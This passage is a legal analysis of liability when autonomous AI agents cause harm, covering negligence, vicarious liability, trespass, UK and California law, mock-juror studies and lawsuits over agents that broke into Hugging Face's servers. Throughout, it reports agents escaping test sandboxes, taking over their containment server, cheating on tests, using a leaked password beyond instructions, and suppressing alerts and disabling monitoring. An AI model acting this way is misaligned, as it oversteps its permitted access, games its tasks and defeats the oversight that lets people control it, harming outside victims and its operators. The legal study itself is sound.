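This is persuasive for compensation. But Ayres and Balkin would apply a test of reasonableness even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose of a human. If that included serious crimes, the programmer would be the one facing prison and, unlike the agent, has liberty to protect. Presuming that the agent acted intentionally also adds little to the shipping firm's case, because the agent can't pay and the firm still has to show what the freight company should have done differently.

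Courts have centuries of decisions about careful drivers and doctors, but none that define a reasonable AI agent. This is less of a problem under Ayres and Balkin's approach, which judges the people behind the agent, because a court can hear evidence about what a competent engineer does with an alert. Courts also don't have to wait for an industry to agree on its standards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

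Without a settled standard, two juries could reach opposite verdicts about the same test run. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may eventually help, but it was still a draft when its advisers met to discuss it on 26 June 2026, twenty months after the Institute approved the project.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that amounts to a list of features for developers to build. Under it, an agent should describe any high-risk act and get a person's confirmation before doing it. It should also indicate how certain its advice is and where it came from, and periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer should keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The standard has the considerable advantage that a judge can find out whether these features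 exist without understanding how the model works.

It is less certain that these safeguards would prevent an intrusion. A confirmation step helps only if the agent can't get around it, and OpenAI's agents took over the server that was supposed to contain them. One person also couldn't sensibly approve the actions of 1,200 agents working at once. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make decisions people can't interpret at such speed and scale.

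### Why an agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The doctrine applies only to wrongs committed by another person. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't commit a tort, so the freight company is not vicariously liable for what the agent did. The shipping firm therefore can't use the doctrine to avoid arguing about who ignored which alert. The freight company would be vicariously liable for Ruth if she was negligent.

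Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would extend the doctrine to AI systems by analogy. Lior compares them to "judgment-proof" agents, who have too little money to be worth suing. The victim of such an agent recovers from the principal, the person the agent works for, and Lior thinks whoever controls an AI system should pay in the same way. Other writers have compared AI systems to products, animals and slaves. Lior argues that these comparisons lead to the same result, in which a human pays for harm done by something that can't pay. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI, while the victim can do little to protect itself.

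Vicarious liability depends on the employee being legally responsible for a tort. Even a penniless employee can be responsible, but an AI agent cannot, so the analogy between them omits this requirement. Lior's practical argument is stronger, but it is an argument for strict liability. It also requires identifying the principal, who might be the developer, the deployer or the user. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* assigns that role to the deployer, who would be liable for harm the machine causes in the course of its deployment.

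An employer is vicariously liable for a human employee's tort only if the employee committed it within the scope of employment. An employee can break the employer's rules and still be within that scope. A driver who speeds against orders while making a delivery is within it, but one who drives across the country to see a friend is not, which lawyers call a frolic. As with corporate crime, American courts commonly ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer, so liability can depend on intention even under a doctrine that seemed not to require it.

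The freight agent used the password to finish the company's report, so a court that treated it like an employee would probably find the act within the scope of employment, although the agent had exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's agents are harder to classify, because they were cheating on the company's own test. Unless an outsider hijacks it, an agent nearly always acts in pursuit of some version of its task, since it has no personal business to pursue. Very little would then count as a frolic, and the deployer's liability would be almost as wide as strict liability.

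### Sorting an agent's acts by its log

Yao reaches a different conclusion about frolics, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together. Yao distinguishes between using an AI as a simple tool, planning with it, and "autonomous drift", in which it abandons any plan the user could have endorsed. Under this framework, a court would use the log to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk without confirmation.

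In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised end if the log connects it to the goal. The closest human parallel is an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. Clients are generally not liable for their contractors' torts, so responsibility would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit.

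Yao would call the agent's act a frolic if no chain of steps led from the user's goal to the harm. An example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm when the user has asked for nothing of the kind. The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability.

The freight agent's login was another unauthorised means to an authorised end. The log starts with a request for a price report and leads step by step to the shipping firm's database. Under this approach, a customer who had only ordered the report would probably owe nothing. That result is sensible, but the framework is less useful when one company both gives the instruction and controls the agent's access, as the freight company and OpenAI each did. It also relies heavily on the log. Like Gervais and Nay, Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences against a company that failed to keep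 a proper log.

### Trespass to chattels

Victims in the United States may also have a claim for trespass to chattels, which is intentional interference with someone else's movable property. American courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. The defendant must have meant to use or touch the property, or known that this was substantially certain to happen, but need not have meant any harm or known that the property belonged to someone else. For example, a person who takes someone else's umbrella, believing it is their own, has the necessary intent.

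Anthropic's mistake might therefore protect it less well here than under the CFAA. Anthropic meant its models to break into machines it believed were part of a simulation, and a plaintiff could compare this to taking someone else's umbrella by mistake. Nobody at OpenAI meant to touch Hugging Face's servers, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI would have to attribute the agents' apparent purpose to the company. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California treated visits by automated programs as the act of the company that ran them, but the company had deliberately sent them to eBay.

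The plaintiff must also show harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked, and the staff's lost time was not harm to the computers. A claim over the copying of the shipping firm's prices would probably fail for the same reason. Hugging Face has a stronger case because OpenAI's agents did more than copy its files.

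### The British Legal Statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under a leading judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on how English private law deals with harm caused unintentionally through AI. The statement is not binding, but Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

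Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" support the shipping firm's broad description of the harm. The taskforce thought liability unlikely when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have used its power to prevent the misuse. A victim in England may therefore have a better claim against the developer or deployer when nobody ordered the attack than when a criminal did, although an ordered attack is much easier to prosecute.

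The taskforce was more cautious about general-purpose models. According to Whittaker, it concluded that their developers are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. This would tend to make the deployer the main defendant. The taskforce didn't accept that anyone can be vicariously liable for an AI system. But as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the final version adds that some duties can't be delegated. A hospital that must treat its patients safely would probably be liable if an AI harmed them, even if it used the AI carefully. A stranger whose server an agent enters will rarely be owed such a duty.

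The final version also covers causation in more detail. When several parties have breached their duties and no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm, a court may ask whether each breach materially contributed to it. The taskforce also confirmed that a victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages, though under English law it can never eliminate them.

According to the law firm Bristows, the draft treats the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. The same elements apply to both, but *Spartan Steel* shows that liability for economic loss can be much harder to establish. In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper relates the statement to the Hugging Face attack and expects judges to be unimpressed by the argument that "the AI did it", which California has barred by statute. The firm does not predict how a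 court would divide the damages.

The Law Gazette reported that Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged two possible gaps. One is harm that occurs even though everyone behaved reasonably, since strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act doesn't cover pure software. The other is the difficulty of proving causation when an autonomous system made the decision. Lavy considered the causation gap more theoretical than real, because courts have coped with similar problems in asbestos disease cases. The gap for blameless harm is harder to dismiss, because if a careful tester's agents escape through a flaw nobody knew about, the company they break into may be unable to sue anyone successfully.

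### Whom mock jurors blame

American juries often decide how much each party is at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each read two of four short stories about accidental harm involving AI. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data after the man who managed the server had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They did so again after learning that an AI can't legally be at fault, and a third time with a calculator that converted their percentages into money.

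About 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. When they had to reassign that share, they gave some of it to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the deployer's from 40% to 30%. The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should take all of the AI's share, which is only one view of what would be fair. If everyone's share should instead rise in proportion, 27% of judgments shifted extra blame to the victim or the user.

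In the story about the deleted data, participants assigned the victim an average of 41% of the fault once the AI was excluded. That should worry a company with exposed passwords, particularly in a state that awards nothing to a victim with half the fault. Participants rarely adjusted their findings to avoid such cut-offs. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned of the rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. In one of the ten, the participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

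Nguyen and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to collect the whole award from any deployer or user who was negligent. This would protect victims when a user can't pay, but not when jurors shift the AI's blame onto the victim alone, as they did in 24% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. The participants read short texts on their own, without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. None of the stories was about a break-in, and all of them had a separate user. In a case like Hugging Face's, where one company was the developer, deployer and user, a juror who didn't assign the AI's share of the blame to that company would have few others to assign it to besides the victim.

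Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story much closer to an unmotivated intrusion. In five online experiments, each with 50 to about 160 participants from Britain and the United States, people read about a user, an AI and some hacked bank accounts. In the basic version, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the loss on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 80 and the user 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's rating was 62 and the user's was 82. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as its methods did not significantly change the ratings.

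Participants blamed a human who chose to hack more than an AI that did the same. The human received a rating of about 92 when an AI had asked them to make money, compared with about 80 for the AI when the roles were reversed. Adding a developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. Participants judged a developer that had skipped its security tests about as severely as one that had seen a danger in the results and released the system anyway. Lawyers would normally consider ignoring the warning much worse. But the two versions also differed in what the user had asked for, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a warning.

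The user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 when the story described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. An expert witness who explains the system component by component might help a deployer's defence in the same way, though the experiment tested only a user.

Carro and Lagnado warn that their results depend on context and on what people say they think, and all five experiments used variations of one fictional crime. Participants also rated each party separately, whereas jurors usually have to make the shares add up to 100%. Most of the real intrusions of 2026 began with a security exercise, but the story didn't say whether the instruction was part of one. Carro and Lagnado accept that this omission might have affected the answers.

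## The California lawsuits and the ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred companies in civil cases from arguing that their AI agent acted on its own, for example when it broke into someone else's server. Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion, both filed in San Francisco Superior Court, may show how much the ban helps a plaintiff when nobody at the company wanted the break-in.

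### What section 1714.46 removes

Assembly Bill 316 added the ban to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The definition of artificial intelligence includes systems with any level of autonomy (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so the ban covers a loan-scoring program as well as an agent.

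The section covers developers, deployers and companies that adapt someone else's model. It is less clear whether it covers a firm like Irregular, which supplied the test environment in the Anthropic and Meta cases. If a court found that Irregular had not used the models, the firm could still try to blame the models.

*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the announcement from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, mentions AI that coaxed children into self-harm. Krell did not present the bill as a law about hacking, but its wording is general. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

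Companies were unlikely to win with this defence anyway. In 2024 Air Canada in effect told a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument without needing a special statute.

A defendant in California can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to the Legislature's analysis. Suppose the shipping firm sues the freight company in California. The freight company can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose to use the leaked password, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the login, that pausing the first batch would not have prevented it, or that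 the shipping firm should have kept its password secret. It can't assign a share of the fault to the agent, which is not a legal person, but the section doesn't stop a jury from moving that share to the victim, as some of the mock jurors did.

Permitted and forbidden arguments can be hard to separate. A defendant may argue that nobody could have predicted the attack, which is a claim about what people were able to know, but not that the agent decided to do it, which is a claim about who made the choice. A defence lawyer will often want to use the same transcript for both, and a judge will have to decide how much of it the jury may hear for the permitted purpose.

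### Why the plaintiff must still prove knowledge

Section 1714.46 takes away a defence, which is a reason for the defendant to win even if the plaintiff has proved every element of the claim (everything the claim requires). The section does not treat an agent's knowledge as the company's, or excuse a plaintiff from proving knowledge when it is an element.

If the shipping firm had to prove that the freight company knew about Thursday's break-in, the freight company could win without mentioning the agent's autonomy. It could just point out that the shipping firm had no evidence that any employee knew. The shipping firm might reply that "we didn't know" is the forbidden defence in other words, because the agent's acting by itself was the only reason the staff didn't know. That reading would turn every claim based on knowledge into something close to strict liability, and a legislature that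 wanted such a large change would probably have made it explicitly.

The section is therefore most useful in a negligence case, where the plaintiff has to prove carelessness and the defendant might otherwise treat the agent as an independent cause. It is much less useful under a computer-crime statute, which the first of the two lawsuits relies on.

### The nonprofit's case

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST says OpenAI broke the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of California's Penal Code. It alleges that OpenAI "[k]nowingly and without permission" accessed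 Hugging Face's systems or caused somebody or something else to access them (complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", a category that includes viruses and worms.

The phrase "causes to be accessed" suits an AI agent well, because LASST only has to show that OpenAI brought about the entry into the servers, not that OpenAI entered them. OpenAI started the agents and supplied the machines they ran on. "Knowingly" is also less demanding than the intentional access that the CFAA requires. Under the Penal Code's general definition, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know that the act is illegal. A manager who discovers a break-in and lets it continue knows about it, even if he doesn't want it to happen.

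LASST has two ways to prove knowledge. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges in its complaint that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

There is plenty of evidence of the agents' knowledge. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as out of scope and unethical, and quotes one that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Attributing that knowledge to OpenAI is harder. The complaint says "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which would be conventional law if "agents" meant employees. For software, a court would have to create the rule, because section 1714.46 doesn't supply it. Such a rule would have odd results. The more clearly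 a company told its agents what was off limits, the more likely they would be to write down that they were breaking the rules, and the easier it would be to prove the company's guilty knowledge. Section 502 also defines a crime, so a judge might hesitate to adopt a reading that could make a company criminally liable on the basis of a transcript nobody had read.

The law on the employees' knowledge is settled enough, but the evidence is weaker. LASST contends that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off the filters and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those decisions are good evidence that OpenAI took a risk. The alerts of May and June come closer to proving knowledge, but they mostly concerned OpenAI's own systems rather than someone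 else's computer.

LASST could argue that section 502 covers access to "any" computer, so an employee who knew the agents were entering outsiders' systems need not have known which ones. That argument is sound, but it works only if some employee knew at least that much. OpenAI's internal messages might show that one did, and LASST will be able to demand them if the case continues long enough.

The complaint also makes a claim that may not depend on section 502. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff sue over the breach of another statute, which is how LASST uses section 502. Under the "unfair" part, LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz connects this with an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations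 to make cyber defence an immediate priority. California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy in existing law. Under either test, LASST could win without proving that anyone knew about the intrusion.

### Whether LASST can sue, and what it wants

Under Section 502, the owner or lessee of a computer or data can bring a civil suit if they have suffered damage or loss. LASST owned nothing that the agents touched, so it has to rely on the Unfair Competition Law. To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. LASST says its staff spent "dozens of hours of work" explaining the incident to officials, campaigners and the public, time they would have spent on other projects. It has held three briefings so far.

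LASST's argument for standing has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The doctors' association had spent roughly 200 hours or more responding to a health insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, however, and OpenAI can argue that explaining technological dangers to regulators is LASST's ordinary work. If the court agreed, it could dismiss the case without considering what OpenAI knew.

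LASST wants its legal fees and an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's systems without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't offer private plaintiffs. The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

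As drafted, though, the main part of the injunction might not prohibit a repeat of July. If "knowingly" refers to what people at OpenAI know, another break-in that nobody noticed would not violate the order. An order that repeats a statute also gives engineers little guidance. LASST also asks the court to ban unfair business practices, a ban that could cover careless testing but is even less specific. An order requiring test machines with no route to the internet, or a person with the authority to stop a run after an alert, would be easier to enforce and would not depend on anyone's state of mind.

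### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face owns the servers and could bring its own claim under section 502, but it is not a party to LASST's case. Whitmer called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for "structural reasons". This explanation comes from the plaintiffs.

Ordinary commercial reasons might explain why Hugging Face hasn't sued. The two companies worked together to reconstruct the attack, and AI developers, including OpenAI, publish models on Hugging Face's site. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security, including how a malicious dataset could make a server reveal its credentials. The amount Hugging Face could recover may be too small to justify suing. It also has no need to hurry, because section 502 gives a victim three years to sue. Hugging Face has the best claim to compensation,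 but for now it is leaving the legal questions to plaintiffs who can't recover any.

### The Attorney General's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't need to show a loss of his own, because he sues on behalf of the people of California. His office had already opened a formal investigation when it served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to its announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, and in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* he accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages.

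Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The word "missed" would seriously weaken a criminal charge, because a person who missed a sign didn't know what it meant. It matters little here, because neither of Bonta's main theories requires him to prove that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. He was less guarded in a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), where he wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

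Under one theory, Bonta says OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, while it failed to follow its own policies. The Unfair Competition Law requires him to show that these statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on them. The agents' state of mind is irrelevant to this theory because people wrote the assurances.

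The break-in alone doesn't prove that the assurances were misleading, because a well-built sandbox can have an undiscovered flaw. Bonta's better evidence is that OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after it had taken the compromised package server offline, and that the responders to the June alert had let the run continue. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI may answer that it published its general promises alongside warnings about the risks, and that a reasonable reader would not have taken those promises as a guarantee.

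The other theory is public nuisance, which has long covered polluted rivers, blocked roads and noisy factories. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have created or helped create it.

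A defendant can be liable for nuisance without having wanted the harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint in older houses. The companies had not meant to poison children, but they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. If a court applied the same standard to OpenAI, Bonta would have to prove that the company knew its tests were dangerous. That would be far easier than proving it knew about a particular intrusion, because OpenAI ran the tests to measure how well its models could attack computers.

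Bonta may have more trouble showing that the harm was public. Hugging Face is one company, and its servers are private property. Bonta therefore presents the attack as one of many, alongside intrusions into code databases, reference websites and foreign government systems. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and argues that any computer connected to the internet is at risk. A court would have to decide whether a widely shared risk counts as an interference with the public, or whether more people must first be harmed.

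Some courts have also resisted expanding nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it didn't think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. That argument is weaker for OpenAI, because it was not selling the research model, and agents escaping from a test are more like a leak from a factory than a product that a customer has taken home.

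Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the danger, change its practices and pay civil penalties. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on whether the court counts one attack, each intrusion or each misled customer.

### OpenAI's replies

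OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a serious incident but said LASST's suit was "completely without merit". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said Bonta's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also promised that OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

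Other developers' models have also broken into outside systems, but that is a weak defence for OpenAI. A driver can't normally escape a speeding fine by showing that other cars were going as fast. The argument may even help Bonta, because if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too. It is a stronger objection to the remedy, since an order that slowed only OpenAI's testing would leave its competitors free to continue.

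Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Whitmer is one of the lawyers. The plaintiffs cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to Philadelphia's police and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. Suing five companies makes it harder for OpenAI to complain of being singled out, but it also means the plaintiffs have to connect the companies' different failures to a single unlawful or unfair practice.

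Florida is seeking a more drastic remedy. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state filed in June.

### What a ruling would settle

In early December 2026, LASST's case was less than ten weeks old and Bonta's was less than three. A defendant in California often begins with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. A demurrer could let the judge decide, well before any trial, whether an agent's knowledge can count as its company's, but not what OpenAI's staff actually knew.

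If LASST won by proving that employees knew about the access or had deliberately avoided finding out, the ruling would leave largely open whether companies are liable when their staff simply failed to notice. If it won because the agents knew, almost any deployer whose agent broke into a system could face a claim under section 502. Either way, other trial judges would not have to follow the decision unless an appeals court had endorsed it, and federal courts would still apply their own reading of the CFAA. The ruling would not determine how much compensation Hugging Face is due or convict anyone of a crime.

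If Bonta wins on the misleading statements, the ruling would establish that AI companies must describe their safety measures accurately. A company could comply by promising less, without making its tests safer. The nuisance claim could have a greater effect on testing, because a court could order specific precautions without finding that anybody intended or knew about the attack. OpenAI and the state could also settle, in which case the company might accept new testing rules without resolving who is responsible for an agent's decisions.

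## Strict liability and product liability

A victim has no negligence claim if a careful tester's agents escape through a flaw nobody knew about. The victim might still recover under strict liability, because that liability is based on the activity the defendant chose or the product it sold.

Krook recalls Andreas Matthias's view that when a machine's maker can't predict what it will do, we must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for its actions. Strict liability is a third option, which courts have long used to let people keep reservoirs, elephants and explosives on condition that they pay for the damage.

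### Escaped water and wild animals

John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the courts made him pay. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

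A company like Hugging Face would get little help in an English court from the rule on dangerous things that escape, although the rule looks well suited to a sandbox. Later decisions limit it to exceptionally dangerous uses of land and to claimants whose own land is harmed. In 1902 a telegraph company sued because stray current from Cape Town's trams was garbling messages in its undersea cable. The Privy Council accepted that the rule could cover electricity but rejected the claim, because the current had not damaged the cable and would not have troubled a neighbour with less sensitive equipment. A company whose data an agent has copied is in a similar position. In 2003 Lord Hoffmann remarked that counsel could not find a successful claim under the rule since the Second World War.

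Animals are a closer comparison because they can cause harm by acting on their own. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to classify AI agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent.

The Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, still sorts animals in roughly this way. If a species is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained, the keeper is liable for any damage the animal does, whatever its individual temperament. In a 1957 case under the older common law, a circus elephant went after a small dog and knocked down a booth, injuring the woman inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow and had acted out of fright, but still held the circus liable.

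For other species, such as dogs and horses, the claimant has to prove three things. The damage must be of a kind the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or likely to be severe if it did. That likelihood must come from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or that are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about those characteristics. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), frightened horses broke out of a properly fenced field and caused a car crash. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, because horses bolt when they panic and the owners knew this.

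The agents of 2026 behaved somewhat like those horses. Many did ordinary work until they met a task they could not complete, and then they started breaking into things. Under a rule modelled on *Mirvahedy*, a company that knew its agents tended to do this when stuck would be liable for the next break-in, even if it did not know where that would happen. The rule would still require knowledge of the tendency, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of one by 27 June.

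Courts are unlikely to apply the Animals Act to software, but a legislature could copy its structure. It would have to decide who counts as an AI agent's keeper. Under the Act, the keeper is normally the animal's owner or whoever possesses it, which suggests that an agent's keeper would be its deployer. A developer that sells access to its model is more like a breeder, who stops being the keeper once the dog has a new owner.

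### Six factors for an abnormally dangerous activity

An American court would probably start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under section 519, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the resulting harm to people, land or movable property, even after taking "the utmost care". The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors that a judge weighs together to decide which activities qualify, and no single one is essential. A court could apply these factors to the testing of an agent that can attack computers and has its filters switched off.

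One factor is a high degree of risk of some harm. AISI's agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 attempts, which is a high rate. Anthropic's rate per run was far lower, but not negligible given how many runs the company does. This factor favours strict liability if the judge accepts that an intrusion harms property.

The likely harm must also be great. Most of the damage so far has been stolen data and clean-up costs. But one of OpenAI's agents held a key it could have used to delete Hugging Face's machines, and an agent with the same access in a hospital could do far worse. This points towards strict liability, although the argument relies mainly on harm that has not happened yet.

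The tester has a better argument on whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A tester can likewise argue that an agent on a network with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger. The victim can reply that OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws and that nobody can promise a perfect sandbox. On the known facts, this factor counts against strict liability, because simple precautions were available in each of the main incidents. A victim who sues for both negligence and strict liability therefore has a problem, since evidence that the tester was careless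 also suggests that care would have been enough.

Whether the activity is in common usage is easier to decide. Only a few companies and government bodies test advanced agents with their filters off, just as few people use dynamite, so this factor favours strict liability. It would not favour strict liability for the freight company, which used agents to compile a price report, because ordinary office use of AI is already common. Courts have long treated driving as too common to be abnormally dangerous.

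Another factor is whether the activity is inappropriate for the place where it is carried on. Blasting may be acceptable in a desert but not in a city. An isolated network is a suitable place to test an agent, but an agent tested on a network connected to the internet could reach millions of other computers. The factor therefore tends to favour strict liability when the test network is connected, though I expect judges to disagree because the Restatement's drafters had physical locations in mind.

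The last factor compares the activity's value to the community with its danger, and it favours the tester. Governments and developers run such tests to find out what a model can do before criminals find out. But value doesn't always protect a defendant. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), a shell from a Fourth of July fireworks display flew sideways and injured spectators. The Washington Supreme Court agreed that the display was valuable and the fairground a suitable place for it, but still held Pyrodyne strictly liable because no amount of care makes fireworks safe.

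The result therefore depends heavily on whether a careful test would be safe, and a judge who follows Posner would probably rule for the tester. The Institute's later *Restatement (Third)* makes that outcome more likely because it requires a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and copying a database is not physical harm.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, because nobody knows how to make such a model reliably safe. His argument applies more strongly to deployment than to testing, since a developer can test a model on an isolated network but a released model has to work in the outside world.

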